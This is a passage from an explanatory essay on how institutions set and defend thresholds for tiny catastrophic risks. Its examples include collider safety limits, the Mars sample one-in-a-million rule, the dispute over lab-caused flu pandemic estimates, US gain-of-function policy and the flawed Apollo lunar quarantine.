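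It is also doubtful that anyone could show that an experiment meets such a limit, because the safety argument might be flawed. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were both one in a million, the resulting risk would be 10⁻¹², a thousand times the 10⁻¹⁵ limit that Kent reached without counting future lives. Kent thought that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have strengthened RHIC's bounds considerably. Even so, the limit is more useful for identifying weak bounds than for certifying that an experiment is safe. Kent's more practical proposal was to agree on acceptable bounds in advance, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

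### The one-in-a-million rule for Mars

Space agencies agreed on a number in advance. Since the late 1990s, planners of missions to bring rock back from Mars have followed a rule that the chance of releasing a single unsterilized particle above a certain size must be below one in a million. The figure comes from a 1999 letter by John Rummel, NASA's planetary protection officer. According to the European Science Foundation, Rummel adopted a level that governments and the public already widely accepted and that was strict enough to reveal the design problems and costs of such a mission.

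That acceptance goes back to American food regulation in the 1970s. Regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to be of social concern or to justify spending resources on control, according to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a threshold of this kind for traces of cancer-causing drugs in meat. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of research notes on the agency's published rules, reports that the FDA began with one in 100 million in 1973 and settled on one in a million, a hundred times more permissive, in its final rule of 1977.

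Other regulators then took up one in a million for different purposes. The FDA's figure is a person's chance of getting cancer over a lifetime, while Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the same number for the chance of dying in a single year, which adds up to about 70 in a million over 70 years. Hospitals apply it to the chance that a microbe survives on a sterilized instrument. The US health agency that recommends this standard has called the choice "strictly arbitrary". A European Science Foundation study, which Rummel co-wrote, found it almost impossible to justify the number but recommended keeping it for Mars.

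The study did change the size of particle that the rule covers. The old limit of 0.2 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) was meant to catch the smallest free-living cells, but biologists had since found smaller ones. The European Science Foundation also wanted the rule to cover anything resembling a virus, the smallest of which measures about 0.017 micrometers, or a gene transfer agent, a virus-like package that carries DNA between bacteria, so it lowered the limit to 0.01 micrometers. Measurements of real organisms could settle the size limit, but no measurement could settle whether the probability should be one in a million or one in a billion.

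The rule limits the chance of a release, and a release is only one of the steps that would have to occur before anyone came to harm. The particle would have to contain something alive, which would then have to survive on Earth, multiply, spread, and infect or displace the life already here. The overall risk is

P(harm) = P(release) × P(harm | release).

The rule caps the first factor at one in a million and leaves the second unspecified. The European Science Foundation illustrated this with Ulysses, a space probe launched in 1990 carrying plutonium. Reviewers calculated that an accident would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by at most 1.5 in a million, and that the chance of a harmful release was below 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives a risk below 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Scientists know what plutonium does to the body, but nobody can calculate how likely a Martian microbe would be to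 cause harm if released. Most experts think the likelihood is very low. If so, the rule limits the risk of harm to far less than one in a million, but this depends on their judgment about Martian life.

Earlier rules for protecting other planets from Earth's microbes did account for one of the later steps. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, they limited the probability of contaminating a planet to 1 in 1,000, and the formula included the chance that a microbe would grow there. Engineers know a good deal about how terrestrial microbes grow, but they would have to guess how any microbes in samples from Mars would, so it was sensible to limit the probability they can calculate. But a mission can then meet the one-in-a-million rule without anyone having estimated the danger.

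In 2023 a safety panel of the European Space Agency asked for an update of the 2012 study. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) summarizes the results. The new review kept the particle size and the one-in-a-million probability threshold, which under the agency's current standard must hold for the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars. It called the threshold "a practical convention" and suggested that what risk the public accepts may be changing after recent pandemics. It also recommended that agencies reconsider the probability framework at once if a mission confirms signs of life on Mars before the samples come back. Such a discovery would raise the chance that a release does harm, so under the formula the chance of a release would have to fall.

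The next samples may come from China's Tianwen-3 Mars mission and fall under Chinese rules. The mission is due to launch around 2028 and return around 2031, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026). *China's Mars Sample Return Mission* (Lunar Exploration and Space Engineering Center, 2026) places it in restricted Earth return, the strictest international category, and describes national standards for containing the samples, but gives no maximum probability of release.

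### Whether any risk is small enough to ignore

A conventional threshold can be useful even if nobody can justify the exact number. An agency that had to investigate every imaginable danger would never finish, and investigating the remotest ones would leave less time for likelier ones. Estimates of very small probabilities are also mostly guesswork. Nobody can tell a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻¹⁸ by experience, so a policy that treats them differently is based on how someone built a model. And people constantly ignore small risks in order to do ordinary things such as crossing a road.

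The trouble is that a cut-off gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the risk. Imagine a program of 10,000 experiments, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster. Every experiment passes a one-in-a-million test. The program as a whole has a chance of about

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000,

and fails it badly. Anyone who wants approval can exploit this by asking for it one experiment, or one day, at a time. A risk of 1 in 100,000 over ten years is less than 3 in a billion per day. Nobody needs to be dishonest for this to happen, either. A hundred laboratories may each judge their own contribution negligible, and a safety review that checks several disaster scenarios separately can dismiss every one without adding them up.

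Aviation regulators set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the possible failures. As the European Science Foundation recounts, records showed about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. European regulators therefore set a target for new designs of one such system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a probability of one in a billion per hour. An engineer can't make a failure acceptable by counting it as two, because the two would have to share the same allowance.

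This works because an aircraft has natural limits and the regulator is responsible for all of it. Speculative catastrophes have no such boundary, so a threshold might apply to one collider, to all colliders, or to everything humanity does in a century. If the threshold covers too little, a large risk can be split into parts that each fall below it. If it covers everything, the total will always exceed it, and no individual risk will be small enough to ignore. The best an institution can do is set the limit for a whole program over its whole life, including every known way it could go wrong, and ask who else is running similar programs.

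Even a well-chosen probability cut-off treats a small chance of one death the same as an equal chance of extinction. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes that US agencies should not ignore a catastrophic risk purely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. The natural alternative is to compare expected losses without a cut-off, as Kent did.

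That approach has the opposite weakness. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises in return to save 10¹⁸ lives by magic. If the victim thinks there is a one in 10¹⁵ chance that the stranger will do so, handing over the wallet would save 1,000 lives on average. However doubtful the victim is, the stranger can make up for it with a larger promise. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth betting on.

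Kent's figure of 10⁻²² shows how a safety policy might face the same difficulty. The figure assumes that people stay on Earth. If they settled other planets, there could be many times more future lives, and the acceptable risk would shrink by the same factor. The arithmetic provides no point at which to stop counting future lives, so the limit on risk depends on speculation about the distant future.

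One reply is that a claim becomes less believable as its stakes grow. The stranger can name any number, so a bigger promise deserves more suspicion. This answers the mugger well but does little to answer worries about a collider, because its critics didn't invent the size of the world's population. Another reply is that remote possibilities on opposite sides roughly cancel, as with the dropped pencil. The wallet's contents might save more lives if the victim gave them to a charity. This doesn't settle the collider case either, because the critics can describe how a catastrophe could happen.

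Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies calculate expected losses, but distrust any result that depends on a very low probability of an enormous loss, and also justify their decisions in words. This leaves room for judgment, but it also lets an agency reach whatever conclusion it likes. Because the agency must publish its reasons, others can at least object.

### A bar that falls as the stakes rise

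Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a simple rule: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If L is the size of the loss and c is the largest expected loss that an institution is willing to ignore, it may ignore a probability p only when

p < c/L.

Doubling the loss halves the probability threshold. Kent's calculation uses the same idea and takes c from radiation policy. Price, a philosopher, wrote the article in response to commentators who dismissed warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Price argued that anyone who wants to dismiss such a warning bears a heavy burden of proof because of the harm that would result if they were wrong.

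For a sense of scale, Price turned to commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and called that a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk from AI. Price's own rule implies a much lower figure. If a serious accident kills 200 people, the equivalent for 8 billion is

10⁻⁷ × 200 / 8,000,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵,

which is close to Kent's limit. The comparison also needs a unit, and it is unclear whether the counterpart of one flight is a year of AI development, a single new system, or the whole technology.

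The rule doesn't help an institution whose probabilities are wrong. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. A stricter target wouldn't have helped as long as managers believed they were meeting it.

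Price acknowledges that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry, since a low enough bar might prohibit almost anything, and suggests relying on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. Price considers the objection irrelevant to AI because many experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Expertise is a sensible filter, though it works best when the relevant experts are easy to identify and mostly agree. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* were easy to identify because they had designed the part that failed. Leading AI researchers disagree about extinction, as Price notes, and the rule then favors the worried side because that side's mistakes would be less harmful.

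How small a probability an institution can dismiss depends on what it is deciding. Looking into a danger takes some specialists a few months, so even a very small probability of human extinction can justify it, and Price's rule is most convincing there. Canceling a line of research, however, may prevent cures or discoveries that would have saved lives. An emergency room can treat every chest pain as a possible heart attack because the tests are quick, but it would not operate on every patient with chest pain.

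## Multiplying unlikely steps: estimates of laboratory-caused pandemics

An institution that has chosen a threshold still has to show that the feared disaster's probability falls below it. A catastrophe that has never happened has no past rate to measure, but the steps leading to it may be more familiar, so analysts often estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. If a pandemic requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 1,000, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion.

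The argument needs three premises:

1. The disaster can't happen unless every step does.
2. The estimate for each step is sound.
3. Each estimate still holds once the earlier steps have happened. (If the steps are independent, this is automatic.)

In the winter of 2014–15, two sides in the dispute over gain-of-function research on flu estimated the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic using the same chain of steps and the same accident records. Their estimates, published six weeks apart, differed by a factor of about 40 million.

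### The calculation by Lipsitch and Inglesby

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started with infections among laboratory workers. The US government keeps a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins called select agents. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories working with them reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. The laboratories had accumulated 2,044 laboratory-years of work, which gives

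4/2,044 ≈ 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.

The true rate at level 3 must be higher, because the 2,044 years include laboratories at other levels. A second set of records came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose own level 3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers.

The next step is to estimate the chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak nobody can stop. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a computer simulation that put it at 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models that put it at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the wider range by the 0.2 percent yearly chance of a laboratory infection gives a chance of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent that a laboratory will start a pandemic in any given year.

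Past flu pandemics have infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 percent of the people it infected and 60 percent, which is roughly the share of deaths among confirmed human cases of H5N1 bird flu. With 7 billion people, the lowest values give

0.24 × 7,000,000,000 × 0.01 ≈ 17 million deaths,

and the highest about 1.6 billion. (The article prints 2 million and 1.4 billion. The 2 million seems to be a misprint for 20 million, since the later arithmetic only works with the larger number.) The expected loss comes to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work.

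The top of that range combines the worst value for every step, so it is unlikely. The bottom is harder to dismiss, because no regulator would license a factory expected to kill 2,000 people a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high, including better-than-standard laboratories, vaccinated workers and the possibility that a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people.

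### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier, who had led the Rotterdam experiments, quantified those reasons in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). None of the infections reported between 2004 and 2010 involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses as less than one infection in the 70,000 person-years that the records covered, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per worker per year.

He then reduced this for the precautions in his own laboratory. Staff there handle the virus inside airtight cabinets, have long training and work with animals in pairs, and he assumed that this makes infections at least 10 times rarer. Vaccination prevents about 65 percent of flu infections in healthy adults, and antiviral drugs taken promptly after an exposure prevent about 80 percent of the rest:

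(1.4 × 10⁻⁵) × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 10⁻⁷ per worker per year.

With 10 people using the laboratory, that is less than one infection in a million years.

For the chance of onward spread, Fouchier began with the same 5 to 60 percent. He assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would give off 100 times less virus than an untreated one. He also assumed that quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one at most, which reduced the chance by another factor of 100. He then halved it because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people. Multiplying everything together, he concluded that an infection would spread far less often than once in 33 billion years. He called this negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

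The table shows where the gap comes from, for one laboratory with 10 workers:

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per year in the records | 1 in 500 | below 1 in 7,000 | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | no reduction | 10 times fewer infections | 10 |
| Vaccination | no reduction | 65 percent fewer | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs | no reduction | 80 percent fewer | 5 |
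| Less virus from treated workers | no reduction | 100 times less spread | 100 |
| Quarantine | no reduction | 100 times less spread | 100 |
| Adaptation to ferrets | no reduction | half the spread | 2 |
| **Chance of a pandemic per year** | **1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000** | **1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion** | **about 40 million** |

Fouchier thought the assumed death rates were unrealistic but offered no figure of his own, so deaths don't contribute to the gap. Starting from the allergy institute's records instead would widen the gap to about 2 billion.

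Only the figures for vaccines and antiviral drugs come from measured rates of protection against infection, and together they lower the estimated risk by a factor of about 14. The other four reductions lower it by a factor of 200,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how well individual precautions work, but he called his values conservative.

### Why the reductions don't multiply

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's estimate. Fouchier had excluded bacterial infections from the count but left the bacteriology laboratories in the total of years worked, which understates the recorded risk from viruses. If no viral infections are observed over a given number of years worked, the upper limit on the yearly rate at 95 percent confidence is three divided by that number, not one.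 Lipsitch and Inglesby also called the factor of 10 for better equipment arbitrary. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccination and prompt treatment would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

Their more important objection concerns the third premise. Multiplication is valid only if each probability takes account of what has already gone wrong. For two safeguards A and B,

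P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails).

If two safeguards, A and B, each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. If whatever disables A always disables B too, both fail together one time in 100, and B adds no protection.

Several of Fouchier's safeguards depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Workers take antiviral drugs because they know about an accident, and they go into quarantine for the same reason. Suppose that treatment and quarantine together make spread 10,000 times less likely when people notice an infection, but that one infection in 10 goes unnoticed. The chance of spread, compared with having no safeguards, is then

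(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.1.

The two measures reduce the risk by a factor of 10 instead of 10,000, and a stricter quarantine would hardly help. Vaccination would still do some good in the unnoticed cases. The one-in-10 figure is invented, but unnoticed accidents are common. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review that found investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

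All the safeguards can also fail at once if the virus leaves the building. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents in which staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory. In two cases, involving anthrax and Ebola, they wrongly believed it was no longer infectious. In the third, a flu sample contained a dangerous bird flu virus that nobody knew was there. The people who received the material had no reason to use airtight cabinets or take drugs, however well the first laboratory had trained its staff.

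Dependence also affects the starting rate. Many of the workers in the accident records had received vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2 percent infection rate already largely reflects those measures. Subtracting their benefit from that rate counts it twice.

Some kinds of dependence would make a catastrophe less likely. If a flu virus becomes milder as it becomes more transmissible, one that spreads widely is less likely to kill many people than the two separate figures suggest. Six ferrets survived airborne infection in Rotterdam, which is some evidence for this, but so small a sample is compatible with a death rate as high as 46 percent. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cite an H7N1 virus that became transmissible among ferrets without becoming less lethal.

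Lipsitch and Inglesby also applied the point made by Ord and colleagues about flawed arguments. If there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's model is badly wrong, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000 a year (the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's two figures), the overall risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year. That is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate. The same correction would change Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate much less, because that estimate is not far below the chance of a mistake.

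### The Space Shuttle as a check

Nobody can test a claim about 33 billion years, but the Space Shuttle flew often enough to test estimates of its safety. NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, which implies an average of one loss in about 270 years of daily launches. Engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were lost, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. That is a rate of about 1 in 68.

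The chance of losing two or more of 135 flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and about 39 percent by the engineers'.

In an appendix to the *Challenger* report, Richard Feynman described where the low figure came from. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rockets had failed. A safety official thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might reduce this to 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that the number must be far smaller because the shuttle carried people and so had to be more reliable. Fouchier's method was more careful, since he named each precaution and took some values from medical studies. But he too started with an observed failure rate and divided it by large, mostly unmeasured factors to account for taking more care than others did.

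*Challenger* is also an example of safeguards failing together. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber rings to hold back hot gas, one as a backup. On the morning of the launch, the cold had stiffened both. Multiplying the two rings' failure rates at ordinary temperatures would have given a low probability of both failing, but that estimate did not apply in the cold.

### The record of laboratory accidents

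The accident records provide some evidence, but both sides can find support in them. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of select agent releases filed by US laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 involved infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. The total also exaggerates the danger somewhat, because high-containment laboratories have to report minor faults. Fouchier's example, recounted on the blog virology.ws, is a computer crash that released nothing.

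The worldwide record is worse. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in the late 1970s, and outbreaks of SARS linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Most of these laboratories were unlike Fouchier's, but not every laboratory that makes transmissible flu viruses will be like his. In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air among mammals. At the rates Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, 14 laboratories would have a 1 to 13 percent chance of starting a pandemic within 10 years.

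Fouchier replied that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 10 laboratories each working for 10 years without an infection would establish with 95 percent confidence only that the infection rate is below 3 percent per laboratory per year. That limit is 15 times the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Unreported infections weaken the evidence further, since many laboratories don't routinely test their staff for infections they never noticed.

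The 1977 flu comes closest to being an example of the whole chain. The virus was nearly identical to viruses from about 1950, which is strong evidence that someone had stored it, because flu viruses change constantly as they circulate. How it got out is much less certain. According to the virology.ws post, it probably came from a laboratory, but there is no evidence of an accident, and it is equally likely that researchers gave people the virus deliberately in a clinical trial. Fouchier similarly noted that scientists at the time tested both weakened and ordinary strains on people and worked with limited containment.

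The episode therefore can't supply an accident rate for a modern laboratory, but it does cast doubt on the first premise. If the virus escaped from a vaccine trial, it bypassed every step in the calculation about infected laboratory workers. Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps estimates the risk from only that one route.

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news site's article about new American rules, reports that some people still suspect an engineered virus while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. A laboratory origin would add a pandemic with millions of deaths to the accident record. That would make very low estimates for the whole field impossible to defend, though it would not directly refute an estimate for one laboratory in Rotterdam. An animal origin would leave the dispute as it was in 2015.

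### The Gryphon assessment

The US government commissioned a larger study from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes eight months of work on accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits in research on flu viruses and coronaviruses. The team compared modified strains with wild ones to assess how much modification changed the risk.

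The firm made that choice partly out of necessity. Ritterson and Casagrande, two of its researchers, later explained that too much data was missing to measure risk in absolute terms. They called the gaps in knowledge about laboratory safety "large and stunning", and noted that researchers could in principle collect much of the missing data.

A relative result can't show that a risk is negligible. A modified virus that is 10 times as dangerous as a wild one may pose a tiny risk or an intolerable one, depending on how dangerous the wild one is. Readers wanted an absolute figure anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on the assessment for a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 percent that an accident in this research in the United States will cause a pandemic. It doubles the range to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that three-quarters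 of the research happens elsewhere. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year.

Given what Ritterson and Casagrande say about the data, only the rough size of these numbers deserves much weight. Even so, they are far higher than Fouchier's. Ten American laboratories as safe as he believed his own to be would have a combined risk of at most 3 in 10 billion a year, and the lowest figure attributed to Gryphon is more than 60,000 times higher.

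### What the research is for

The case for accepting some risk depends on the benefits. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the Rotterdam and Wisconsin teams wanted to find genetic markers that would show when a wild bird flu virus was becoming able to spread among mammals. Health officials could then watch for those markers and respond earlier. CDC scientists have said they sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in H5N1 there, and that markers helped them recognize the threat from H7N9, another bird flu. The experiments also showed that H5N1 needed only a few mutations to spread through the air between ferrets, when some experts doubted it was a serious pandemic threat. In the longer term, Fouchier aims to understand flu well enough to predict and prevent pandemics, which he considers far more likely to start in nature.

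Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that the experiments produce useful knowledge, but they object to comparing the experiments with doing nothing, because the same money and time could go to safer flu research, better vaccines or wider surveillance. They argue that only the extra benefit over those alternatives should be weighed against the risk. They also doubt that genetic markers can identify dangerous viruses. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that officials treat as a warning sign, so surveillance based on that mutation might have directed attention elsewhere.

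Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed out that Fouchier's defense weakens the case for benefits. If only one in four strains that spread among ferrets is dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still high, and three out of four warnings based on those strains are false. They conclude that this might cancel or even reverse the public health value. That seems too harsh, because a warning that is right one time in four would be very useful if ordinary bird flu viruses are dangerous far less often. However, nobody knows how often the warnings are right.

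### From a pause to a funding ban

US policy has moved from weighing these risks case by case toward refusing to fund the most dangerous experiments. Researchers acted before the government did. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible, and the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

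In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. About 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health may have met that description. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) helped design the Gryphon study, and a working group of the board used its results in a draft report (NSABB, 2016). The board recommended ending the pause once the government had a system for managing the risks. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that health officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of proposals to enhance pathogens in ways that would make them likely to spread widely and cause serious illness. The review exempted naturally occurring strains, whatever their pandemic potential.

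The reviews drew criticism for their secrecy. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish each review before the experiment began. A broader policy issued in 2024 combined oversight of enhanced pathogens with oversight of research that someone might misuse. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules.

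The United States Government (2026) issued its replacement policy on July 20, 2026. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied on lists. It names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the consequences could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce one of these outcomes goes to a single independent review body.

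This policy leaves much less room for dismissing a risk by multiplying the small chances that each safeguard fails. A laboratory can't qualify for funding by showing that its cabinets, vaccines and quarantine make an escape unlikely, because the required safety plan must explain how the researchers will avoid making the dangerous agent at all. The risk can still be dismissed at an earlier stage, because an experiment doesn't count as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would consider that outcome "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy gives no numerical threshold for "highly unlikely", and the same experts would have to judge it before doing the experiment, when they know least.

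A ban also has drawbacks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training than take the risk of prohibiting disease research. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, although the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Even Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, thought the policy's vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict.

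The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, and the institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The 2025 suspension remains in force until both the guidance and the independent review body are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies this to the projects the agency had already paused. Privately funded research falls outside the ban, though institutions that receive federal money must report it.

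A separate proposal could supply some of the data that both sides lacked in 2015. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards and replace the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA. Institutions would have to report every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, as well as any incident at the two highest biosafety levels, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026). Calculating a rate from those reports would also require figures on how many laboratories work at each level and for how long, which Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish in 2015.

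## Containment will hold: Apollo quarantine and Mars samples

Space agencies have had to promise to contain organisms that may not exist, whereas a laboratory that works on bird flu knows what it is containing. The agencies argue that even if a sample carries something harmful, it can't get out. For that to be true, everything that might carry the organism has to pass through the barriers, the barriers have to stop an organism of unknown size and behavior, and people have to keep them closed until tests show that the sample is harmless.

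This is a different claim from saying that the sample contains nothing alive. The two combine as

P(living organisms escape) = P(life in the sample) × P(escape | life in the sample).

An institution can multiply the probability that a sample contains life by the probability that it leaks, if it has estimated each one honestly. But people who feel sure the sample is dead have little reason to put up with an expensive and awkward quarantine. When asked about leaks, they can answer that there is nothing to leak, and when asked how they know that, they can point to the sealed laboratory. They can use each claim to excuse weakness in the other, and both happened during Apollo.

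### The committee and the open hatch

In July 1964 scientists and federal officials met to discuss whether astronauts might bring back lunar microbes. They concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon, and they recommended isolating returning crews for at least three weeks. According to a Deccan Herald report on the historian Dagomar Degroot's 2023 study in the journal *Isis*, they also expected that quarantine would eventually fail and could at most slow the microbes down until scientists found a countermeasure.

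In 1965 the US Public Health Service threatened to use its legal power to keep the astronauts out of the country. NASA then conceded that it was "morally obligated" to prevent contamination (Carter, 2001, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*). An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination began work in early 1966, with members from the health, agriculture and interior departments, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. But in August 1967 the regulatory agencies agreed to take no action affecting the lunar program unless the committee was unanimous, which gave NASA a veto because it had a seat. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before compromising containment, except where the safety of the mission required it.

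The original plan was for a crane to lift the sealed capsule, with the crew inside, onto an aircraft carrier. The National Research Council's *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* (2002) records that in October 1966 planners discovered that no American carrier had a crane rated for that load in high seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the ocean. The capsule would also vent its cabin air at 10,000 feet during the descent, and NASA rejected a 30-pound filter for the vent because of its weight. Deke Slayton, who directed flight crew operations, argued that filtering the vents after splashdown would make the cabin dangerously hot and fill it with carbon dioxide within about 12 minutes.

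Wolf Vishniac, the Academy's representative, thought opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. The committee's chairman, David Sencer, wrote to NASA's administrator in April 1969 that the plan "violates the concept of containment", but accepted it for the first mission. In exchange, the crew would vacuum up moon dust on the way home, filters would clean the circulating cabin air, and the astronauts would put on isolation suits with respirators before climbing out.

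The respirators stopped 99.98 percent of particles 0.3 micrometers across. Against a poison, that would prevent nearly all the harm. An organism that reproduces is different, because a single survivor may be enough. Suppose that an infected astronaut breathed out 10,000 such particles. The chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.9998¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

The suits probably leaked in other ways too, since the crew found seawater inside them.

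NASA left another gap deliberately. Its guidelines put human life ahead of quarantine, so if an astronaut became too ill for the laboratory to treat, doctors would move the patient to a hospital. The policy was humane, but a severe illness after a trip to the Moon was the main event the quarantine was meant to contain.

### An untested laboratory

The crew and the rocks went to the new Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. Inspectors had found 140 deficiencies there in December 1968. In a month-long rehearsal the following March, every one of its laboratories had at least one break in containment. The autoclaves, which use pressurized steam to sterilize whatever leaves the sealed area, were among the worst equipment. *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* (Felton, 2023) quotes Degroot's finding that tests had exposed critical faults in them for almost a year. Federal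 officials had repeatedly asked for repairs, but there wasn't time to finish them before the landing.

John Hodge, who led the inspection, suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, which makes people very sick for several days but seldom kills them. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the interagency committee also advised against it, because a leak might have incapacitated much of Houston. That worry was reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same building would protect the whole Earth from an unknown germ. According to Carter, nobody tested containment with a live agent or went back to check that NASA had made the changes the inspectors wanted. The people in charge of each area signed certificates that their own laboratories were ready, the last one less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

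Over the next three weeks, gloves tore, a bag of samples leaked, and an autoclave line sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. Degroot counts 24 people who were quarantined for possible exposure. Carter, who once worked in the laboratory, mentions only two breaks in containment and six laboratory staff. *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* says the 24 were exposed while helping the astronauts out of the capsule, but the Deccan Herald attributes the exposures to failures in the laboratory, which fits the recorded accidents better. After Apollo 12, a cut glove sent 11 more people into isolation, but others who had been in the room left before the guards arrived.

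The staff's attitude explains much of this. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Quarantine of Apollo Lunar Samples* (2002) reports that many of the scientists and technicians thought the Moon was obviously sterile. They also knew that the capsule had already been open to the Pacific, so strict security in Houston seemed pointless, and many breaches went unreported. The belief that there was no hazard was making containment worse, and an engineer who estimated the chance of escape from the quality of the seals alone would have missed this effect.

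The National Research Council concluded that the quarantine "would have to be judged a failure". It found that if the samples had contained lethal microbes, they would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston.

### What NASA told the public

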